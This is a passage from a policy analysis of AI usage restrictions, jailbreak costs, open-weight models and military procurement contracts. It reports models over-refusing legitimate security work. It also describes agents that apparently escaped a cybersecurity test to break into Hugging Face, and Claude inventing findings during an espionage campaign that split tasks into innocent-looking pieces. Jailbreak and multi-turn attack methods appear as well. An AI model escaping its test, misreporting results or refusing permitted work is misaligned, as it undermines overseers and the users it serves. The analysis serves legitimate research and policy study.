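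Refusals can also vary from one attempt to the next. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security operations in two or three runs out of five. The paper argues for models built specifically for security work. Such models would help defenders, but someone would still have to decide who may use them.

Over-refusal has already hindered defenders responding to a real attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, and finished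 in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Saebo and colleagues report that the intrusion came from OpenAI's own agents, which had left the confines of a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His company depends on open models, so he has an interest in making this argument. In its own disclosure, the company is more careful and adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The episode does show that in cybersecurity the text of a request reveals little about its purpose. An investigator has to paste in the attacker's commands, which makes the request hard for a filter to distinguish from an attacker's request for help.

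Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that AI agents inspect a system before deciding whether to test it. Agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, and always agree to attack practice targets. Every other decision would depend on context, and they acknowledge that most security work currently falls into this last group. When they gave eight models tasks on realistic sites in the four forbidden fields, an agent inspected the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Later models may well do better, but inspection can only establish what a system is. The owner's consent to a test is usually recorded elsewhere, and Jones and colleagues accept that agents cannot reliably verify it.

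### Intelligence and targeting

Requests for intelligence analysis are usually the hardest to classify as permitted or prohibited, because the text seldom shows whose records the agency is using, how it obtained them or what it will do with the result. A filter can search for the name of a dangerous organism, but it can't reliably distinguish Americans' location records from anyone else's, because the records differ only in their coordinates, which don't show citizenship.

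Targeting has the same difficulty. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find military vehicles in satellite images and rank the sites by recent activity. The list could help officers plan a strike, but it could also help inspectors verify a ceasefire or an aid agency route a convoy. Anthropic bans fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that attack without a person deciding first. The model would produce the same list whether or not a person later made that decision. A model running the weapon directly would have more evidence, since it could detect that its output goes to a firing system, but it might still be unable to check whether an officer has approved the target.

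Some misuse in this field leaves traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that the cases included state surveillance and software for weapons, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic's investigators could study each operation on the company's own service, but they cannot observe use of Claude Gov in this way. An American agency using a model it has bought is also an ordinary customer, so its use does not raise the suspicion that a foreign state's use of a commercial account does.

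The tests by Weidener, Wintermute, Saebo and Campbell cover only biology and cybersecurity, so the claim that permitted and prohibited uses are harder to tell apart in intelligence work is based mainly on reasoning about what a request contains. That reasoning is fairly strong for requests to link records, but it would be weaker for a request that states its purpose, such as one to list a politician's critics, which a model could easily recognise and refuse.

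### What history and better reasoning can add

Defenders of model-level restrictions can fairly object that a modern system can judge a request using the whole conversation, the account's history and its own reasoning about what the user is trying to achieve. If a request is ambiguous on its own, the requests before it may make its purpose clear.

The best-known real case partly supports them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such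 as moving from exploring a system to attacking it.

The attackers' software divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators presented the work as defensive testing. Claude carried out the tasks without the context that would have shown their purpose. The sustained activity eventually led to the campaign's detection. At its peak, the campaign involved thousands of requests, several per second, a rate no human team could have matched. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

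This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has reason to present its detection work favourably. But it also makes an unflattering admission, that Claude helped with successful break-ins before anyone intervened. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, which made it less useful to the attackers because they had to check its results. The pattern across requests revealed misuse that the single requests had hidden, but too late for the organisations already attacked, and a slower or smaller operation might have produced no such pattern.

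Research on monitoring supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that see one exchange at a time struggle when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and that detection improves when the system also considers the user's earlier requests. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence that uses earlier requests even when the service cannot trace who sent them. Because the vast majority of requests are harmless, such a defence can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones, even with a low error rate. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) adds that the same visible requests may come from one group working together or from several unconnected users, which limits what any record of them can prove.

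Better reasoning can also help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a biology task worded to hide its purpose, which is to get around the safety screening of DNA orders. The older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. This suggests that newer models are much better at recognizing the hidden purpose. However, the two newer Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts at another task in the same test, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from discernment and how much from general caution.

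The same doubt applies to a second experiment, in which Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the biology tasks instead of doing them. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 percent. But in one setup GPT-5.5 itself refused 20 percent of the routine tasks, compared with 4 percent when it was asked to do them. Wintermute and colleagues call the results preliminary because the providers' filters blocked so many requests that few reached the model.

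What users say about themselves does little to help a model tell permitted from prohibited use. Saebo and colleagues placed a short explanation before some of their security tasks, such as that the user worked on a security team or was testing a client's systems with permission. Of the five models, three barely changed their behaviour, Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones. Ignoring an explanation, even from an honest defender, is sensible if an attacker can write the same sentence.

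History and reasoning therefore help most where the evidence exists but a filter has missed all or part of it, as with a toxin in a data file or a break-in split into separate tasks. They help much less with an agency whose entire history looks like lawful analysis. If its analysts link records every day, a search that breaks the rules will look like any other.

### A measurement that would settle the matter

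The existing tests do not quite measure whether a model can tell permitted from prohibited use. Campbell and colleagues' test had real users with a known purpose, but all of them were defenders, so it could reveal only wrong refusals. Weidener and colleagues sorted their main prompts by the organism involved, and Saebo and colleagues by how close an answer comes to a finished attack. Both are reasonable measures of danger, but some users are permitted to receive dangerous answers.

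A decisive test would use real requests whose purpose is known from what the users later did. For each field, it would pair permitted and prohibited requests that involve the same technical task. The system would judge each request four times, with more information each time: the request alone, then the conversation, then the account's history, and finally verified facts about the customer and the source of the data. At each stage, the testers would record t and f and calculate what share of flags would be correct at the rate of misuse found in real traffic. Human experts would judge the same material, to show whether a poor result comes from the model or from a lack of evidence.

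If t − f were close to 1 when the system saw only the request or the conversation, and f were low enough given how rare misuse is, developers could rely on limits in the model for that field. If t − f rose only when the system also received verified facts, the limit would depend on whoever supplies and checks those facts. If t − f stayed low even with verified facts, users would probably be settling on a purpose after they receive the answer, and control would have to cover what happens to the output. The results might well differ between biology, cybersecurity and intelligence work.

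Testing on real traffic matters because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use. But prohibited requests are hard to collect from real traffic. The nearest source is accounts that developers have already banned, which include only the misuse that somebody noticed. A test built on these accounts would leave out misuse that looked entirely normal, so it would overstate how well detection works. For intelligence work, the agency would also have to let an outsider compare its requests with how it later used the answers.

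## Whether restrictions hold against determined users and unrestricted rivals

A model that can recognise a prohibited request may still answer it if a user gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak. Users can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards or none. A government that dislikes one supplier's terms can likewise buy from a competitor.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has estimated what it costs to break the safeguards of leading models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four closed models, using 360 harmful requests split evenly between five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it obtained usable answers to at least three quarters of the requests in one domain. This is a sensible bar because someone building a weapon needs help with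 many steps.

The team's software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The cost figure is the average amount an attacker with the same software would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
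| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For the two models that resisted every attack, the estimated cost is only a lower bound. Timm and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation, but the basic reasoning is that if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000 (with 95 percent confidence), so an attacker should expect to need more than 330 attempts. The real cost could be far higher, and there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

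FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. An attacker without FAR.AI's software would have to build something similar, but a skilled attacker could do much better than random search, as the expert's results show. The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24 percent of the successes that human reviewers identified. But the team did not check whether the answers were correct, and a novice might not notice a mistake.

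Costs also varied by domain, and finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity cost only $24. In biology, the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks against the earlier Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5, though the newer model did no better in the other four domains. An older Grok model was the best at separating sensitive from harmless prompts in Weidener and colleagues' biology test. Although the tests used different versions of Grok, the two results suggest that a model can be good at recognising dangerous requests and still be easy to trick.

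FAR.AI's results apply only to requests that a developer should clearly refuse. Experts reviewed half of these requests to remove any that had an ordinary legitimate use or were harmful only because of the user's stated intent. This makes the test of safeguards fair, but it leaves out the dual-use requests that are hardest to classify.

The cost figures also don't measure the effect on honest users. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions. This probably made a biology jailbreak harder to find, but it also blocked questions from vaccine researchers.

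FAR.AI used the same set of attacks to write a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a leading model would have to prevent any readily available attack from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Developers could meet the standard with defences that their competitors already use and have described publicly, so a developer that fails cannot claim that no better defences are known. Passing is less informative because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but can be particularly effective against well-defended models.

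### What skilled attackers achieve

Government testers have spent longer on individual models and devised new attacks for them, and have always bypassed the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

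But the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and Sol fits this trend, but it does not show that those models would withstand a specialist working for a week.

Safeguards have improved unevenly, and dual-use work is among the areas with the least improvement. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a UK AISI researcher put the time needed to break safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests that misuse with few legitimate counterparts may be easier to block without hindering honest users. If so, protection will tend to be strongest in fields where legitimate and harmful uses overlap least.

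More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Most of the difference seems to come from how much effort a company puts into its defences. This is encouraging, since companies with weak defences could copy those with strong ones, but it also means a company can release a very capable model with poor protection.

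Bengio and colleagues report progress in combining several layers of safeguards, such as safety training, input filters and output filters, but find that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Their figures come from developers' own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the success rate within ten attempts fell but remained relatively high. Because these tests don't involve a user asking for prohibited help, they are weak evidence of how easily someone could get instructions for a weapon.

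The value of adding layers of safeguards depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still does. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend separate layers to monitor the model's reasoning, its internal activations, and the text going in and out.

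Persistence also helps attackers. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 closed models in *proprietary problems* and found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 11 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for single prompts. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 3 to 25 percent. Amazon's three Nova models resisted longer conversations better than single prompts. For one Grok model, turning on a reasoning setting coincided with a 45-point fall in the success rate of the longer attacks. A business that builds on such a model could therefore weaken its protection considerably, perhaps unknowingly, by changing a single setting.

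### Models that users run themselves

Most of these defences disappear when users can download a model and remove its filters and refusals. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies that people already have. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The safeguards of recent open-weight models have performed poorly in tests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro were brittle across several high-risk domains. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

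FAR.AI's own work shows how easily people can switch models after a refusal. Timm and colleagues needed AI models to rate how dangerous their test requests were, but the closed models often refused, so they used open-weight models instead. They also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the requests. Their purpose was legitimate, but an attacker could switch models as easily.

Some limits remain even after release. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down harmful models, which significantly hinders casual users but not anyone who already has a copy. Developers can also test before release whether a model would be too dangerous without its safeguards. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its high-capability thresholds. This is probably the most reliable limit for an open-weight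 model, but it works only if the model's dangerous abilities stay weak, and competition pushes developers to release more capable models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models were many years behind the best closed ones, their weak safeguards would matter less. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year in February 2026, and most later estimates are shorter. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives an average of about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which has the newest figures, Raschka (2026) measures how long open models take to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

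The gap in cybersecurity appears to be somewhat wider. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a newer open model, GLM-5.3, and an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show whether the gap has started to grow again.

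Models whose capabilities are months apart can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately planted route through it, so the result applies more to small, badly protected organisations than to a bank.

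Open models can also be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that one long run on the same simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the least capable of the three, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, and may make up some of the difference by trying many targets.

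### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers make each model as open as its demonstrated safety justifies, instead of choosing simply between open and closed release. Most models could remain freely available. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't give them the model's weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

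Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and test models against specific threats, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues suggest using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

The proposal would give developers better reasons for their release decisions, and the sandbox keeps a developer's filters and records in place. Checked downloads are riskier because a single careless or dishonest researcher could make the model permanently public. A leaked model keeps working, whereas a stolen medical database loses much of its value once its records are out of date.

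Tiers also need cooperation from nearly every leading developer. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic judged in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical or biological weapons, while DeepSeek released the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure the danger that worried Anthropic. Still, a developer that holds back gains little if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. No common international standard existed when they wrote, and governments may not want to impose one. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

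### What imperfect restrictions are worth

Model-level restrictions can reduce misuse even if some people can break them. A safeguard that costs $14,000 to break will stop many people who would try one that costs $58, including teenagers and impulsive attackers, who often have little money or patience. A foreign intelligence service, however, can easily afford $14,000. The results from FAR.AI and UK AISI support the claim that some developers have made misuse much harder, but they don't measure how many people give up. That depends on attackers' motives and on what alternatives they can find.

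FAR.AI also points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so the cost that matters is that of the cheapest model good enough for the job. If both Sol and Grok 4.5 would do, that cost is $58, and improving Sol's safeguards further would not raise it. If only Sol would do, its safeguards matter a great deal. Kimi K3's failure to take control of any target in the browser test is therefore good evidence for protecting the best closed models, at least in cybersecurity.

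That advantage is temporary, but it may give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI calls the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it easily an "adaptation buffer". During this time, security teams can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open model. The estimates of the gap suggest a buffer of roughly three to seven months.

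Whether that buffer is long enough depends on what defenders need to do. A software company can often repair a known flaw in days, but preparing for a new biological threat could take years. The institute's cybersecurity results do not show how long the buffer is in biology, and the institute warns against applying them to other abilities. The buffer would also disappear if somebody stole a leading model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

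Failed attempts on a closed model can also give an attacker away. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a probability d of getting the attacker's account closed, and that the attacker continues until one of these happens. The probability of succeeding first is

p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding (p) and a 5 percent chance of being detected (d), the attacker succeeds about 29 percent of the time. Someone running an open-weight model at home faces no detection, so a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. An attacker who can open three accounts, one after another, succeeds about 64 percent of the time, so detection works much better when a banned user cannot return under another name.

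The value of d is the least known part of this argument. FAR.AI's figures measure how hard it is to find an attack, but not how likely the developer is to notice the search. Anthropic's discovery of the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 shows that detection can work against a capable group, though Anthropic discovered the campaign after some of the break-ins had happened. If an attacker switches to another company's model, that company won't have the record of failed attempts unless the companies share what they know.

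### Governments can change suppliers

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made a similar argument about governments a week before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he defends Anthropic's right to refuse work it objects to and calls the threatened supply chain designation disproportionate. But he thinks Anthropic's refusal cannot restrain the government, which "will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else".

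He proved largely right, as OpenAI and other companies soon made agreements with the Pentagon. But changing suppliers was difficult enough that President Trump allowed six months to phase out Claude. A company with a clearly better model can therefore cause difficulties by refusing, but only until a more willing competitor catches up.

Rozenshtein also asks readers to imagine a different administration that wants to drop Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, for refusing to support civil rights enforcement. Most people who side with Anthropic would presumably then want the government to be free to buy elsewhere. The freedom to change suppliers lets the government escape a company's good limits, but it also protects the public from bad ones, so trying to prevent it altogether would be a mistake.

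The replies that help against criminals are much weaker against governments. A government can afford to switch suppliers, and because switching is lawful, it doesn't need to hide its failed attempts. Delay could still be useful if legislators used the time to pass a law, though the stalled bill on purchased data is not encouraging. Even if every AI company refused, an agency could run an open-weight model on its own network. Licence terms would be a weak obstacle. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

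Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and to require public reporting on how it uses them. Congress could also specify what companies must build into or leave out of the systems they sell to the government. Such rules would make some model-level restrictions legally binding on every supplier, so a company could no longer win a contract by dropping them. The rules would not cover an open-weight model that an agency downloaded and altered itself. To cover such models, Congress would have to restrict what the agency may do, whatever model it uses.

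## What procurement contracts can and cannot enforce

Until Congress passes such rules, most limits on the government's use of AI beyond existing law will come from the contracts under which it buys models. Jessica Tillipman, who heads the procurement law programme at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) and considers it badly inadequate. Her main point is that a limit's value depends on how the government bought the model, because that determines who can write the limit into the contract and what happens when somebody breaks it.

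### Three routes and their remedies

Federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that Part 12 tells agencies to buy on the terms other customers get. The seller's usage policy is therefore the starting point. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the seller has to agree and often charges more. It is normal, then, for a supplier to limit what the government may do with its product, which weakens the complaint that Anthropic was claiming an unusual private veto.

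Agencies often get AI such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini as an upgrade to software they already use, and they would have to renegotiate the whole licence to change the AI terms. An agency can also order from a catalogue of contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated, but then it has little authority to change GSA's terms. Part 15 of the FAR gives agencies the most freedom to write their own terms, but the process is slow, so they tend to avoid it for AI.

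If an agency breaks a usage limit in a FAR contract, the supplier can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The supplier usually has to keep supplying the product while the claim is pending, and if it wins, it usually gets money. The agency can end the contract at any time for its own convenience.

The second route is the Other Transaction agreement, which agencies use for research, prototypes and some production. The Pentagon used these agreements in 2025 for its deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The FAR does not apply to them, so either side can propose any terms. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply either. A supplier has a disputes procedure or a right to terminate only if it negotiated one at the start, when the two sides were on good terms and may have given little thought to either.

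On the third route, the model reaches the government inside another company's product. Claude, for example, runs on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The developer has a commercial contract with that company, the integrator, which has its own contract with the government. If the two contracts differ, an agency can comply with the one it signed and still use the model in a way the developer forbids. The developer would then probably have to enforce its terms against the integrator, which is also its customer.

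None of these routes gives a supplier a good way to stop a forbidden use while it is happening. Ending the contract withdraws the product from every user, including those who respected the limits, and by then the forbidden use has already taken place. In wartime, the supplier may not even be able to withdraw the product. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

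### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic, and published part of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The published text lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI said the agreement contained the two limits Anthropic had wanted, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But the published text mostly states these limits by citing existing rules, such as the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. It bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

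Repeating the law in a contract has some effect. OpenAI normally couldn't sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the violation as a breach of its contract. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which would prevent the Pentagon from gaining new uses by loosening its rules later. Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, finds only limited support for this in the published text. The text cites the January 2023 version of the weapons directive, but OpenAI has not published the wording that would fix the other rules at their current versions.

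If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon could rewrite its own directive, but the contract would still require it to follow the old version. However, a contract that preserves today's surveillance law also preserves the gaps in it, so an agency that profiled protesters using purchased data could say it was complying.

OpenAI soon had to revise the text. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. On March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment and two statutes on intelligence work.

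Those opening words can be read in two ways. They may only give the background to the ban, in which case the ban covers surveillance that the law allows, and OpenAI obtained much of what Anthropic had asked for. Or they may limit the ban to what the government was already forbidden to do. Tillipman prefers the second reading because the rest of the published agreement also ties its limits to legal authorities that the government interprets. This reading also helps explain why the Pentagon accepted the sentence days after refusing Anthropic's exceptions.

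The word "intentionally", which the published language also leaves undefined, narrows the ban further. Suppose an analyst uses purchased phone locations to trace a foreign smuggling network, and the model also profiles 400 Americans who visited the same warehouses. The Pentagon could say that it had not intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance because nobody set out to monitor those people. Whether it had broken the agreement would then depend on how it described the task, even though the profiles would be the same. Tillipman suggests either a definition that covers by-products an agency could have foreseen or a procedure that staff must follow whenever such by-products appear.

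Another of the March terms is much clearer. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. This limit depends on who the customer is, which OpenAI can check far more easily than what the customer intends. But the limit leaves other parts of the Pentagon free to analyse records about people.

### When the safety stack blocks a lawful request

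OpenAI also relies on its safety stack, the controls it runs around the model. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on devices such as ones that might carry weapons. It has promised not to provide a version without safety training, and employees with security clearances are to take part in the deployment. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the classifiers and can update them. Unlike a contract claim, a classifier can stop a request immediately.

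The Pentagon has a right to all lawful uses, and Tillipman asks which provision controls if the safety stack blocks one of them. The published text does not settle this. OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are among the contract's "safety and oversight protocols." The Pentagon could answer that the phrase means its own protocols, and that Hegseth's January memo calls for models free of constraints that block lawful uses.

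Altman's remarks to employees suggest that OpenAI is relying more on goodwill than on a legal right. He hoped the quality of its models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If so, OpenAI's discretion may last only while its models are clearly better than a more compliant supplier's.

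The Pentagon seems to have accepted stronger controls from OpenAI than those it punished Anthropic for seeking. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's requests, whereas OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers on the Pentagon's traffic. Tillipman notes the irony and suggests that the government preferred OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the model during an operation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ability to change the classifiers on its own. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, let the Pentagon decide what counts as lawful.

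OpenAI also claims that its deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is fairly plausible for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that chooses its own targets probably needs a model on board. It is much less plausible for surveillance, which is hard to recognise from requests and files alone.

### What the released contracts show

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that an updated contract, numbered P00003, asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI had not mentioned this term, which became public in September through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. A separate document, which the Pentagon and OpenAI signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft,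 that it rejected the wording, and that the final agreement leaves it out.

This may well be true, but Biddle's publication, The Intercept, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If the government's lawyer was unsure which text was in force, the public has little chance of knowing what limits apply.

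The wording also shows that a contract can set requirements for the model itself. A required refusal rate would oblige the supplier to deliver a model that behaves differently, whereas an any-lawful-use clause would not.

Much less is known about the other suppliers. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and their later amendments. OpenAI's is the only contract in the set that covers work on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the terms the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers accepted in May, or tell whether any negotiated a limit that OpenAI did not.

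### GSA's clause for government AI contracts

A week after the ban on Anthropic, GSA proposed a similar rule for the contracts it negotiates on behalf of other agencies. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". Systems also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

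The draft also said that this ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) read the ban as covering filters and other guardrails that act while a model is running. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a classifier but could have kept the refusals its model learned in training. A classifier and training can produce the same refusal, so an official who receives one may be unable to tell which caused it.

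Another law firm's commentary, Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, objected that GSA had not defined "discretionary policies" and that safety measures built in during training are hard to separate from the rest of a model. Without a definition, an agency might have called Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons discretionary too, because they are largely the company's own choice.

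The clause would also have been a problem for small companies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a firm with 200 employees that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, although its only agreement with that developer was a set of standard online terms it could not negotiate.

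GSA withdrew both provisions in June after strong criticism from industry. The new draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and to features the supplier already sells commercially, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also required the government to give the supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

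GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which let it apply the clause before completing a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the rulemaking will include another round of public comment but has no date yet. The clause took effect on October 19 (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Accounts of the final text do not mention a return of the any-lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals.

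The final clause still overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But if the clause no longer entitles the government to every lawful use, a usage policy that bans mass surveillance does not obviously conflict with it. Suppliers may therefore have more room to set limits under GSA's contracts than under the Pentagon's, which Hegseth's memo requires to allow every lawful use.

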